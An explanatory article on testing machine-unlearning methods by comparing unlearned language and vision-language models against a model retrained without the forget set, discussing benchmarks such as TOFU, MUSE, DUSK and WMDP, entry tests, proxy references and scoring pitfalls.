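# Testing machine unlearning against a retrained reference model

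## What a test against a retrained model compares

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. The demand comes largely from law and litigation. European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and writers and newspapers have sued AI companies over unlicensed use of their work. What a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a text is spread across billions of numerical parameters, so an engineer can't simply delete it. The obvious remedy is to remove the text from the training data and train again from the start. For a large model this costs too much to repeat at every request, so researchers have devised cheaper methods that adjust the existing model. Retraining is still the standard against which these methods are judged.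 The strictest behavioural test of a cheaper method is to retrain a model once without the text, at a manageable scale, and put the same questions to the retrained model and the adjusted one.

### Two sets of data and three models

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) set up a case small enough to follow in full. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, a model could not have learned about them elsewhere. One of them is Carmen Montenegro, who writes mostly historical fiction. The researchers then further trained existing language models, including Llama-2-7B, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs.

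Suppose that Montenegro now asks for deletion. Her 20 pairs form the *forget set*, the precisely specified training examples whose influence has to go. The other 3,980 pairs are the *retain set*. The *original model* is the one trained on all 4,000 pairs, and applying an unlearning method to it yields the *unlearned model*. The *reference model* comes from running the same training recipe, from the same starting point, on the retain set only. (Maini and colleagues delete 2, 10 or 20 authors at a time, but the arrangement is the same.)

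A tester asks each model what genre Montenegro writes in. The original model answers historical fiction. The reference model has no information about her, so it guesses. It may answer romance, or it may guess historical fiction by luck. The unlearned model should also guess if the reference does, and should give no answer only if the reference gives none.

The forget set is also a list of examples, not a topic. If a retained author's profile described Montenegro as a rival novelist, the reference model could learn about her from it, and a correctly unlearned model would keep that knowledge too. For models that accept images, *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the forget set as one or more image-text pairs.

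### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training is partly random because, for instance, the order of the examples usually differs from run to run. Two runs of the same recipe on the same data therefore produce slightly different models, so retraining could have produced any of a range of models, some more probable than others.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define two kinds of unlearning in *Position*, a paper about what the word should mean. A method achieves *exact unlearning* if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models retrained on the retain set. This must hold for every training set and every forget set within it, so exact unlearning is a property of the method and can't be established by a single result. Almost no method for large models meets this requirement, so most work aims at *approximate unlearning*, in which the two distributions may differ by up to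 a stated tolerance under a stated measure of distance.

That distance can be measured on the parameters themselves or on behaviour. To measure it on behaviour, the tester fixes a set of prompts and a rule for turning the model's probabilities into answers, then compares the answers. If the two distributions over parameters match, behaviour will match on every possible prompt. A test of behaviour covers only the prompts the tester chose, and two models can agree on all of those while differing internally. Yoon and colleagues consider several distances reasonable and require only that the baseline always be retraining without the forget set.

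One popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Let U stand for the unlearned model and R for the reference model, each as the outcome of a process with some chance in it. For two small numbers ε and δ, the criterion demands that for every set S of possible outcomes

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same inequality holds with U and R exchanged. Take S to be all the models that name historical fiction as Montenegro's genre. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither process may yield such a model more than about 1.105 times as often as the other. With both numbers at zero the distributions coincide and unlearning is exact. Sarwar and colleagues let S range over parameters and outputs jointly, so that their version covers both kinds of distance at once.

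Because the inequality runs in both directions, a method can fail either by leaving too much of the forget set's effect in place or by pushing the model past the point where retraining would have left it. Maini and colleagues point out that the criterion is also difficult to verify after the fact. A behavioural test cannot certify that a model meets it, because the test compares two models on only a finite list of questions. Finding a difference is therefore far more informative than finding none.

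### Why a low score on the forget set proves little

Many evaluations omit the reference model and measure only whether the unlearned model still answers the forget-set questions correctly. A common score is ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Because the original model scores high, evaluators interpret a lower score as more forgetting and a score of zero as complete forgetting.

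A model that has learned nothing about the subject still scores above zero. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on samples from the data set before any training on the invented authors, and 0.98 afterward. Much of the starting score probably comes from shared phrasing. The stored answer to the genre question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gave the same sentence but ended it with "Romance" would match eight of the ten words and still get the genre wrong.

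A model that gives a blanket refusal does far better on this score than one that really lacks the information would. The replies of a model trained to say that it does not know whenever Montenegro's name comes up share hardly a word with the stored answers. The score cannot distinguish a model that lost the information from one that still has it but has learned to withhold it, or either of them from a model that unlearning has wrecked. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set to make its contents less probable. On questions about the forgotten news articles, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100, the reference model 33.1 and the gradient-ascent model 0. The gradient-ascent model also scored 0 on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep, where the reference scored 55.0. When the forget set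 was the Harry Potter novels, the reference scored 28.9 on the forgotten material, and the gradient-ascent model scored 0 on both the forgotten and the retained material.

There is another reason the reference model scores well above zero in the Harry Potter case. Its retain set consisted of articles from a fan encyclopedia about the series, so it could learn facts about the novels without training on the novels themselves. This is common with real data, where the same fact tends to appear in many places. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earthquake in Japan that both a newspaper and Wikipedia describe. If the newspaper has its article deleted, the article's wording should be forgotten, but a model retrained without the article would still report the earthquake's location and magnitude because Wikipedia includes them.

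Jeung and colleagues invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, from an interview to a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 others who appear only there. The first document was the forget set. On questions about the shared professors, the reference model scored 98.3 and the original model 98.6. On questions about the 12 professors found only in the deleted document, the reference model scored 5.2 and the original 83.8. A correct deletion should therefore leave the first score nearly unchanged and lower the second to about 5. None of the nine unlearning methods tested did either. The unlearned models scored between 33.5 and 74.0 on the shared professors, and between 24.3 and 55.1 on the 12 found only in the deleted document.

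Those ranges depend on when the researchers stopped each method. They stopped once its score fell below 70 on a third group of questions, about professors found only in the retained documents. Stopping earlier would presumably have preserved more of the shared facts, but also more of the deleted ones. The stopping point therefore does not account for the result, since the models scored too low on the shared facts and too high on the deleted ones at the same time. An evaluation that looked only at wrong answers about the forget document would have counted the damage to the shared facts as successful forgetting.

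### Reading agreement and disagreement

Once a reference exists, a tester can ask whether the reference has a given behaviour, rather than whether the unlearned model has lost it. A behaviour here can be a correct answer, a turn of phrase, or a skill learned from the forget set that extends beyond its examples. Yoon and colleagues propose an interpretation of each kind of disagreement between the two models. The interpretations of the two agreement cells in the table below follow from the definition of unlearning.

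| | Reference model shows the behaviour | Reference model lacks the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlearned model shows it** | Consistent with deletion: the retained data are enough to produce it | Suggests residual influence of the forget set |
| **Unlearned model lacks it** | Indicates output control beyond deletion | Consistent with deletion |

*Residual influence* is an effect of the forget set that remains after unlearning. In the professors experiment, it is the natural explanation for scores of 24.3 and above on facts that only the deleted document contained, since the reference scored 5.2. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the reference is only one of the models that retraining could have produced, and a lucky guess by the unlearned model counts the same as a remembered fact. If the unlearned model answers a single question correctly and the reference does not,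 that only suggests residual influence. The evidence grows stronger as the same disagreement appears across many questions.

Yoon and colleagues call the opposite disagreement *output control*, meaning that someone has constrained what the model may say rather than removed what it learned from the forget set. The typical case is *suppression*, which stops a model from giving an answer without removing what it learned. The label fits a refusal to discuss an earthquake that Wikipedia still describes, but not the gradient-ascent model that scored zero on everything, which was damaged rather than deliberately silenced about the retained news. The professors experiment also looks more like damage, since Jeung and colleagues attribute the lost facts to the methods' inability to separate what only the deleted document supported from what other documents also supported. The cell in the table therefore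 shows that the unlearned model fails to give answers the reference gives, but distinguishing a deliberate block from a broken model takes other evidence, such as performance on unrelated tasks.

Forgetting more than the reference calls for can matter even to someone who cares only about privacy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital that removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model. If the model then assigns that record a much lower probability than records it never trained on, an outsider can infer that the record was once in the training data, and therefore that the patient has the disease. In their news experiment, gradient ascent combined with continued training on the retain set left a similar trace of the removed data, about as strong as the original model's but in the opposite direction.

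### What four benchmarks measure

Two of the best-known unlearning tests don't make this comparison because they have no reference model. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can make a model forget 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, given only the person's name and the original model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

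| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Main scores | Where a reference model enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, by Maini and colleagues | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Forget quality; general usefulness | Forget quality is a statistical test against the reference. Usefulness involves no reference. |
| MUSE, by Lee and colleagues | News articles, or the Harry Potter novels | Verbatim recall, factual recall, privacy leakage, usefulness on retained data | The privacy formula contains the reference. For the two recall scores lower counts as better, though the results list the reference's scores alongside. |
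| RWKU, by Jin and colleagues | Knowledge about 200 famous people | Fill-in-the-blank, plain and adversarial questions; signs of training membership; effects on related knowledge | Nowhere |
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | Hazardous technical knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy, with 25% as chance; general benchmarks that should hold steady | Nowhere |

Adding a reference to the last two would be difficult even without the expense of retraining. Jin and colleagues observe that a fact about a famous person may come from many places in the training data, and they compare finding all of them to searching for a needle in a haystack. Without a list of those examples, there is no definite forget set to leave out when retraining. Li and colleagues depart from the definition in another way. They give the method a sample of scientific papers and want it to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge,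 including what those papers never mention. Their own method lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, and its score on a test of general knowledge by 1.5 points. That is an impressive reduction in capability, but it doesn't show what the same model would have scored if it had never been trained on those papers, and 29.3% could easily be far below that score.

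Even when a benchmark includes a retrained reference, researchers may not use it. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers run TOFU without the retrained model and instead count how often the unlearned model fails to reproduce the answers. This omits the harder part of the test, which none of the four methods in the original experiments passed, even with only two authors to forget. The statistical test could still distinguish the unlearned models from the reference.

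### Whether it is enough not to answer

The most practical objection to this comparison is that many deployments don't need it. A company that must keep a private address or a copyrighted chapter out of its chatbot's replies only needs to ensure that users can't extract the material, whatever remains in the parameters. A model that faithfully matches the reference might serve the company worse. The reference will repeat the address if a retained document also contains it. If the reference has no information about a real person, it may generate a confident falsehood, which can be more unwelcome to that person than the truth. The company may well prefer a model that declines to answer in both cases, although such a model fails by the table above.

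Yoon and colleagues concede nearly all of this. They call non-disclosure a valuable goal and often a sufficient one, but argue that it differs from deletion and needs a different test. Deletion does not guarantee that a model will answer accurately or decline to answer. If a model retrained without the data would guess wrongly, a correctly unlearned model should guess wrongly too, and a developer who wants it to abstain is adding a policy on top of the deletion. Someone must also decide what such a policy covers. An instruction to forget that Paris is the capital of France does not settle whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital, and retraining cannot settle it either. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) had already distinguished removal from suppression and warned that treating the two as interchangeable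 leads to confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

The reply by Yoon and colleagues argues persuasively that testing whether a model withholds information cannot show that the information was deleted, and that a secret isn't necessarily safe because a model matches the reference. Their contrast between subjective policies and the objective basis of their own definition is somewhat less persuasive. The forget set is a matter of fact, but testers must choose the distance measure and the tolerance, and Yoon and colleagues allow several distance measures. Two testers could therefore agree on the reference and still disagree about whether an unlearned model is close enough to it.

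Non-disclosure can be hard to achieve even though it needs no retraining. Jin and colleagues found that models which had stopped answering plain questions about a famous person revealed more when asked to fill in a blank in a sentence, or when given a prompt written to trick them. A company that wants non-disclosure has to test for it with prompts like these. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as a common name for both goals, with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier also specified what counts as evidence.

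## Building or choosing the reference model

A tester who wants evidence of deletion has to produce the reference model before running any unlearning method. Errors at this stage are easy to miss, because a faulty pair of models still yields scores, and those scores can look like successful forgetting. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the forget set as a list of examples and don't change it afterward.
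2. Find copies of those examples in the retain set and take them out.
3. Train the original and reference models from the same starting point and by the same recipe.
4. Train the reference again with several random seeds, to learn how much references differ from one another.
5. Confirm that the original model learned the forget set and that the reference did not.

### An experiment with image questions

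Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, carried out every step except the fourth and recorded what went wrong. They used three vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text: LLaVA-1.5-7B, BakLLaVA, and a version of LLaVA built on the Qwen language model. They drew 1,000 questions at random from each of two multiple-choice collections, MMBench (general visual understanding) and ScienceQA (school science), and assigned 100 from each to the forget set and 900 to the retain set.

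The original model and the reference both started from the published model and were trained on the questions with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing parameters and trains a small number of added ones, here about 0.1% of the total. This made it possible to do the work on a single graphics card. The original model was trained for eight passes through its 1,000 questions and the reference for eight passes through its 900, for totals of 8,000 and 7,200 question presentations. "The same recipe" could also mean equal totals, in which case a tester would have to show the reference the retained questions more often.

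Khan and colleagues then applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, which set how strongly each update changes the model. This produced 18 unlearned models per run. They did three runs for each of LLaVA and BakLLaVA on each collection, plus one run for Qwen on MMBench, for a total of 234 unlearned models.

Before unlearning, each pair of models had to pass an entry test. It rests on the *memorization gap*, which is the original model's score on the forget-set questions minus the reference model's score on the same questions. If F is the share of forget-set questions that a model answers correctly, and R the share of retain-set questions, the test requires

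F(original) − F(reference) ≥ 0.15

|R(original) − R(reference)| ≤ 0.03

and no copy of a forget-set question in the retain set. The first inequality ensures that there is something to remove. The second guards against a reference that is simply a worse model, since a general weakness would also lower its forget-set score and widen the gap.

| Model and questions | Forget set, original | Forget set, reference | Retain set, original | Retain set, reference | Gap | Result |
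|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.18 | Pass |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.18 | Pass |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Pass |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.21 | Pass |
| Qwen, MMBench | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | Pass |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | Fail |
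| LLaVA, MLLMU-Bench | 0.189 | 0.062 | – | – | 0.127 | Fail |

On MMBench and ScienceQA, models that never trained on the forget set still answered 77% to 85% of its questions correctly. Khan and colleagues attribute this to answers that a model can infer from the retained data, but general ability probably also accounts for much of it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, measured 71.3 out of 100 on MMBench for the same LLaVA model without any of this training, although their scoring procedure may have differed. The original model's forget-set accuracy is only about 20 percentage points higher than the reference model's. A method that reduced this accuracy to zero would end up below the reference by roughly four times that gap.

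Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.15 is a choice. With 100 questions, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is about 0.04 to 0.05, so the cutoff is roughly three standard errors above zero. It doesn't track statistical strength exactly. On ScienceQA, Qwen's gap of 0.14 failed and LLaVA's gap of 0.18 passed, though each is 3.8 standard errors from zero. Khan and colleagues kept the rule after seeing the Qwen result and ran no unlearning on that pair. This excluded a case that was probably usable, but changing the cutoff after seeing the results would have weakened the test.

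They trained each reference only once, which is the design's weak point. The distance between two references that differ only in their random seed is the *noise floor*, and without it a tester can't tell how much of a gap is due to chance. If a second LLaVA reference had answered 85% of the forgotten MMBench questions instead of 81%, the gap would have been 0.14 and the pair would have failed. Repeating the training takes little compute when it updates only 0.1% of the parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, trained five references for each setting they studied, using small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the references' accuracy on the forget set averaged 93.25% with a spread of 0.45 points. That spread is narrow, but their forget set held thousands of images, and models fine-tuned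 on a thousand questions could vary more. Reducing the error that comes from having only 100 questions would also require a larger forget set, since extra seeds don't affect it.

### Copies and shared facts

MMBench has 4,377 labelled rows but only 1,175 different questions. It repeats each question with the answer options in a different order to expose models that favour a particular letter. Khan and colleagues found that splitting 1,000 random rows into a forget set and a retain set leaves copies of about half the forget-set questions in the retain set. The reference model then trains on questions it should never have seen, so its score on them rises and the memorization gap shrinks. Any unlearning method that also trains on the retain set will reteach the answers it is meant to remove.

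Khan and colleagues caught the copies by matching the question text, the sorted answer options, and a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail of the image. This method catches copies with reordered options but would miss a paraphrase. In an experiment, the tester can discard copies before training either model. If the original model has already trained on the copies, the tester has to add them to the forget set.

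The same cleaning is possible at the scale of pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of general text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models, one with certain texts inserted into its training data and one without. They first searched the general text for the passages they planned to insert and removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total. When a planned insertion was so short that it matched many documents by chance, they dropped the insertion instead.

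Facts that independent documents share need different treatment. They stay in the retain set, so the tester has to sort the questions rather than the documents. In the experiment with invented professors by Jeung and colleagues, the memorization gap was 78.6 points for the 12 professors found only in the deleted document and 0.3 points for the 60 shared ones. Had a tester drawn questions evenly from the whole document, the average gap would have been about 13 points. That is too small for the entry test of Khan and colleagues, even though the original model had learned the unique facts well. (The two experiments use different scores, so the comparison is a loose one.)

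Jeung and colleagues point out that even a perfectly retrained model would not treat the deleted document like one it has never seen, because the retained documents support much of its content. A test therefore can't simply check whether the unlearned model treats the deleted document as unseen. Instead, they compare the unlearned model's response to the deleted document with its response to profiles of 120 unseen professors, and then measure how far the result differs from the reference model's result on the same comparison.

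Invented data can also leak in a less obvious way, through skewed values. When Jeung and colleagues first had GPT-4 write the profiles, it gave 2010 as the graduation year in nearly 40% of them and made far too many professors Canadian. A reference model trained on such profiles would learn to answer 2010 and would often be right about professors absent from its training data, which again narrows the gap. Jeung and colleagues revised their instructions to GPT-4 four times to even out the values.

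### Targets that the original model barely learned

MLLMU-Bench, a widely used test of unlearning in vision-language models, consists of invented people with portraits and biographical details. After Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA on it with their standard recipe, the original model answered 18.9% of the forget-set questions and the reference answered 6.2%. That gap of 12.7 points would have passed a cutoff of 0.12, as they note, and it is 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the original model had learned something. Their better reason for excluding the pair is that a correct method can only score within those 12.7 points. Differences between methods in that range are about as large as the sampling error on 100 questions, so the scores can't rank the methods.

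LLaVA can learn the forget-set biographies. In a separate run, Khan and colleagues trained it on 37 of them and 60 retained biographies, with twice as many passes and ten times the learning rate. That model named the right person 62.2% of the time, while a reference model trained only on the 60 retained biographies never did.

Kwon and colleagues report the same failure in MLLMU-Bench and in a similar benchmark, FIUBench. They trained a model on each benchmark, gave it an image and the words "The name of the person in the image is", and measured the probability it assigned to each piece of the correct name. The least likely tenth of those pieces had an average probability of 0.05% for FIUBench and 0.41% for MLLMU-Bench. They also used causal tracing, which disrupts a model's internal state and then restores it one layer at a time to find the layers that bring an answer back. Certain layers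 clearly did so for real celebrities, whom the model had learned about in pretraining, but no coherent set of layers did for FIUBench's invented people.

Kwon and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The first is too little repetition. MLLMU-Bench has one question per person and FIUBench has 20. When the researchers varied the number of questions about a single invented person from 20 to 200, recall rose steeply, though the model began to show signs of overfitting past about 160. The second cause is the form of the questions. "What is the address of the person in this image?" requires the model to recognize the face and then recall the address, and models learn to do this poorly if they are never trained on the second step alone, with questions that give the name. Recall on both kinds of question was best when 70% of the training questions gave the name.

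The paper's own benchmark, ReMem, follows these findings and has 20 invented people, each with 100 images and 100 questions. Training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of exactly correct answers from 13.3% to 91.5%, and from 13.4% to 81.3% on new images with newly worded questions. These gains are convincing evidence that the original model learned the material, but they aren't memorization gaps, because the lower figures come from the model before this training. A reference model would have trained on the retained people and learned the style of the answers and the common values. After unlearning, the 7B models still answered between 21% and 42% of the forget-set questions exactly correctly. The main results include no retrained model, so it is unknown how much of that accuracy is residual influence.

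Khan and colleagues note that FIUBench includes its own check that models learned about the invented people, and its own reference model trained on the retain set. Its apparent failure when Kwon and colleagues used it may therefore be partly due to their training recipe. Longer training fixed the failure on MLLMU-Bench, which supports this explanation. Whether a model has learned a forget set depends on both the data and the training recipe, so a tester can't rely on the benchmark publisher's assurance that it has.

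Programming errors can also leave a model with little to unlearn. Khan and colleagues took working code, reintroduced known errors one at a time, and trained LLaVA briefly on 100 forget-set and 60 retain-set questions from ScienceQA. They measured how much accuracy on the forget set rose beyond any rise on unseen questions. The difference was 31 points with correct code, 2 when training stopped after one pass through the data, and −4 when the code trained the model to predict the question and image as well as the answer. The last result is presumably because a one-letter answer then makes up a tiny share of what the model is learning to predict. Both faulty runs finished without an error message. Anyone who applied an unlearning method to either model would have found low accuracy on the forget set and might well have credited the method. The entry test catches both errors. Two other suspected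 errors, in a memory-saving setting and in the learning-rate schedule, were harmless.

### Substitutes when full retraining is impossible

Yoon and colleagues allow a "principled proxy" in place of the retrained model. Such proxies, called *proxy references* here, differ in which influences they leave out.

| Proxy reference | What it approximates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining only the stage that used the forget set | A model whose later training never included the forget set | Anything the model learned about the same material earlier |
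| A checkpoint from before the forget set came in | A model with no exposure to the forget set | Everything the retain set taught from that point on |
| A full test on a smaller model | The likely pattern of results at full size | Effects of model size and of the amount of training data |
| Pretrained models with and without inserted text | Pretraining without the inserted text | A separate reference for each part of the inserted text |

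Retraining one stage gives the true reference if the forget set entered only at that stage, as with invented authors or professors. Public material may have entered earlier. MMBench and ScienceQA are public, and if LLaVA's earlier training included some of their questions, the original model and the reference both inherited whatever LLaVA learned from them. Khan and colleagues state that their reference is one adapted model, not a model retrained from initialization. Such a comparison can reveal influence from the fine-tuning stage but not from earlier exposure. Any training that came after the affected stage also has to be repeated, since the order of stages can change the result.

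Restoring an earlier checkpoint takes no further training if someone saved it. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that fine-tuned knowledge is an easy target, because reverting to the parameters from before fine-tuning removes it completely and the model does no worse on other concepts than it did at that point. But they find no loss only because they compare against the earlier model. Reverting also removes whatever the model learned from the retain set during fine-tuning, so the checkpoint is a poor guide to the forget set's residual influence. An unlearned model that can describe the 60 shared professors would differ from a checkpoint trained before any professor documents were introduced, and a tester who relied on the checkpoint would attribute that knowledge to the deleted document when it came from the retained ones. The checkpoint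 is more useful when it already shows a behaviour, because the forget set then isn't needed to explain it.

With a smaller model, the tester can train both an original and a reference from scratch and run the whole comparison at that size, but the scores don't carry over to a larger model. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models memorized inserted text after fewer repetitions than their 1-billion-parameter models. Kwon and colleagues found that the same unlearning method left 21.8% of answers exactly correct in a 7-billion-parameter model and 36.1% in a 13-billion-parameter one. Tests on a small model will therefore tend to understate both what the large one learned and how hard that is to remove. Small experiments usually also use less training data, which has the opposite effect. With the same inserted texts, the models that Wei and colleagues trained on 100 billion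 tokens (pieces of words) memorized more than those trained on 500 billion, where the insertions were more diluted. The two effects may not cancel out, so a tester can't simply correct for scale.

The models of Wei and colleagues come closest to a true reference for pretraining. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes, two amounts of text, and training with or without inserted texts. The inserted texts, which include book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, make up 0.08% of the smaller training corpus. Wei and colleagues spliced each one between two documents in an existing stretch of training text and restored the stretch to its original length. Two models that differ only in the insertions are therefore trained on nearly the same text in nearly the same order, which is a closer match than equal numbers of passes over the data can give.

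Whether the suite provides a suitable reference model depends on the forget set. If the forget set is all the inserted text, the model trained without insertions is exactly the right reference. If it is only the biographies, the right reference would be trained on the book passages and test questions but not the biographies, and none of the main models was trained that way. This mismatch probably matters little, because Wei and colleagues also trained three models with one kind of insertion each (copyrighted text, private information or test questions), and the model with all the insertions behaved like each of them on that kind of material.

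Choosing a reference is harder when the forget set contains only some of the biographies. A reference trained on the rest would know the template they all follow and could guess better than a model that had read none. The suite partly solves this because Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256. The biographies with zero copies are of the same kind as the others but were not used in training. Testing the model with insertions on them therefore shows how well a model that has read many such biographies can guess about a new one.

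The suite has only one model per combination, so it can't be used to estimate how much results vary between repeated training runs. Its largest training corpus is 500 billion tokens, far below the 15 trillion that Wei and colleagues cite for Meta's Llama 3.

### Knowledge from pretraining

None of these proxies is available for most of what a commercial model learned in pretraining. As with the famous people in RWKU, nobody can list the training examples responsible, and no saved checkpoint dates from before the model saw them. Chew and colleagues nevertheless argue that unlearning research should concentrate on such knowledge. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning, and applied the same unlearning method and settings to both. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass, while the pretrained knowledge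 declined much more slowly. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that removing pretrained knowledge must reduce the model's performance on other concepts, and that the minimum reduction grows with the amount of forgetting required. A method that matches its reference on invented authors may therefore do much worse on real ones.

The GEMMU benchmark covers 139 real concepts and scores each method by how far accuracy falls on the forgotten concepts and how well it holds up on retained ones, using questions not used during unlearning. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, one method reduced accuracy on text-only fill-in-the-blank questions about forgotten concepts from 70.9% to zero, while accuracy on retained concepts rose from 65.8% to 87.5%. Such figures support the claim that the model has stopped answering these questions correctly, and they show how its accuracy on retained concepts changed. Like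 WMDP's scores, they don't show how a model never trained on the forgotten concepts would have performed.

Reference-free tests try to fill this gap by looking for signs of training inside the unlearned model itself. Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that examples used in training shape the same parameters, which should leave a statistical dependence among the model's internal responses to them. Examples that played no part in training should show less of it. Their test splits a group of examples at random into two halves of n examples each and computes

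HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

This is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a standard measure of dependence that is near zero for independent quantities. K and L are tables, one for each half, of how similar the model's responses are for every pair of examples in that half. H centres these values around their average, and Tr sums the diagonal of the result. Reshuffling one half 200 times gives a distribution of values. The tester builds the same kind of distribution for a group known to be in the training data and for a group known not to be, and classifies the forget set by which of the two it resembles more.

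Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained image classifiers, which had not seen the forget set. For one network on CIFAR-10, it correctly labelled groups from the forget set as unseen 87% of the time using the model's final output and 94% using the layer before. Accuracy depended heavily on the network and the size of the group. With 400 examples and a simpler network, the test sometimes did no better than guessing, and most of its good results needed 1,000 or 2,000 examples. A forget set of 100 questions or 20 invented authors is well below that. The test also requires access to the model's internal responses and examples whose training history is certain. The evidence for it so far comes from image classifiers and one case study of an image generator, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may mistake general deterioration for unlearning.

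In one case from the same experiment, the reference-free test and the comparison with reference models gave different results. One method retrained the classifier with random labels on the forget set. The reference-free test labelled 84% of the forget-set groups as unseen, almost the same rate as for a retrained model, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as strong unlearning. Yet the unlearned classifier still identified 98.6% of the forgotten images correctly, against 93.25% for the references. That gap is over ten times the spread among the references. By the behavioural standard, it is a sign of residual influence that the reference-free test did not detect.

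## Scoring answers and measuring distance to the reference

Once the original model and the reference have passed the entry test, the tester needs a rule for marking answers and a formula for comparing the unlearned model's results with the reference's. A poor marking rule can make very different models look alike, and most of the common distance formulas give a good score to at least one kind of failed unlearning.

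### Checking the marking rule

Khan and colleagues scored answers to their multiple-choice questions in three ways. The first takes the option letter with the highest predicted probability as the model's answer. A strict rule accepts generated text only if it begins with the correct letter or equals the correct option's text. A lenient rule accepts any text that contains the correct letter. When the prompt listed the options, the three rules ranked 20 models in almost the same order. Some evaluation code leaves the options out, and the lenient rule then becomes unreliable, probably because a model with no letters to choose from replies in ordinary words, which are likely to contain an "a" or a "d" by chance.

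The tester can expose the fault with a placebo check, which marks the same replies twice, once against the correct letter and once against a wrong letter from the same question. A rule that measures knowledge should give a much lower score against the wrong letter. On MMBench, the lenient rule gave the published LLaVA model 0.87 for the correct letter and 0.84 for a wrong one. Matching the text of the correct option gave 0.15.

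Khan and colleagues then applied the lenient rule, without options, to models they had trained correctly. The memorization gap fell from 0.18 on both collections to 0.04 on MMBench and −0.01 on ScienceQA. A tester who used this rule would have concluded that the original model had never memorized the questions. The rule also made unlearned models harder to tell apart. Across 12 of them, forget-set accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.97 by letter probability but only from 0.44 to 0.87 by the lenient rule.

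Listing the options doesn't entirely fix the lenient rule. Negative preference optimization, one of the six unlearning methods, makes the forget-set answers less likely while limiting how far the model drifts from the original. At the highest learning rate, the resulting model often listed several letters in one reply. It scored 0.90 under the lenient rule and 0.67 by letter probability, so the lenient rule made damaged output look like retained knowledge.

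Free-text answers have a similar problem. A common score, token F1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the stored one. In the separate run where LLaVA learned 37 invented biographies, Khan and colleagues found a 62-point gap between the trained model and its reference in how often they named the right person. The gap in token F1 was only 18 points (0.452 against 0.276). The reference named no one correctly but still scored 0.276 because biographies share so much wording.

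Before trusting a marking rule, the tester can easily catch these failures by running it on answers known to be right, answers known to be wrong, and placebos.

### Comparing accuracy

The simplest distance adds up two differences. With F for accuracy on the forget set and R for accuracy on the retain set, as before,

D = |F(unlearned) − F(reference)| + |R(unlearned) − R(reference)|

For LLaVA on MMBench, the original model differed from the reference by 0.18 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set, so its D was 0.19. One unlearning method trained the model on wrong answers to the forget-set questions. At the highest learning rate, this method produced the lowest forget-set accuracy of the six methods, and its D was 1.49, nearly eight times that of the original model.

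Khan and colleagues found that what a low forget-set accuracy indicates depends on how strongly the method has altered the model. At the lowest learning rate, methods with lower forget-set accuracy were generally closer to the reference. At the highest learning rate, the order on MMBench was exactly reversed. They therefore split the 234 unlearned models at a retain-set accuracy of 0.70. Among the 170 models at or above this cutoff, lower forget-set accuracy tended to go with a smaller D, but among the 64 below it, lower forget-set accuracy almost always went with a larger D. Moving the cutoff anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80 did not change the direction of the result for the models at or above it.

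D compares totals, so it doesn't show whether two models get the same questions right. Two models that each answer 81 of 100 questions correctly could have as few as 62 correct answers in common. D also counts a point lost on the forget set the same as a point lost on the retain set, which may not suit every use.

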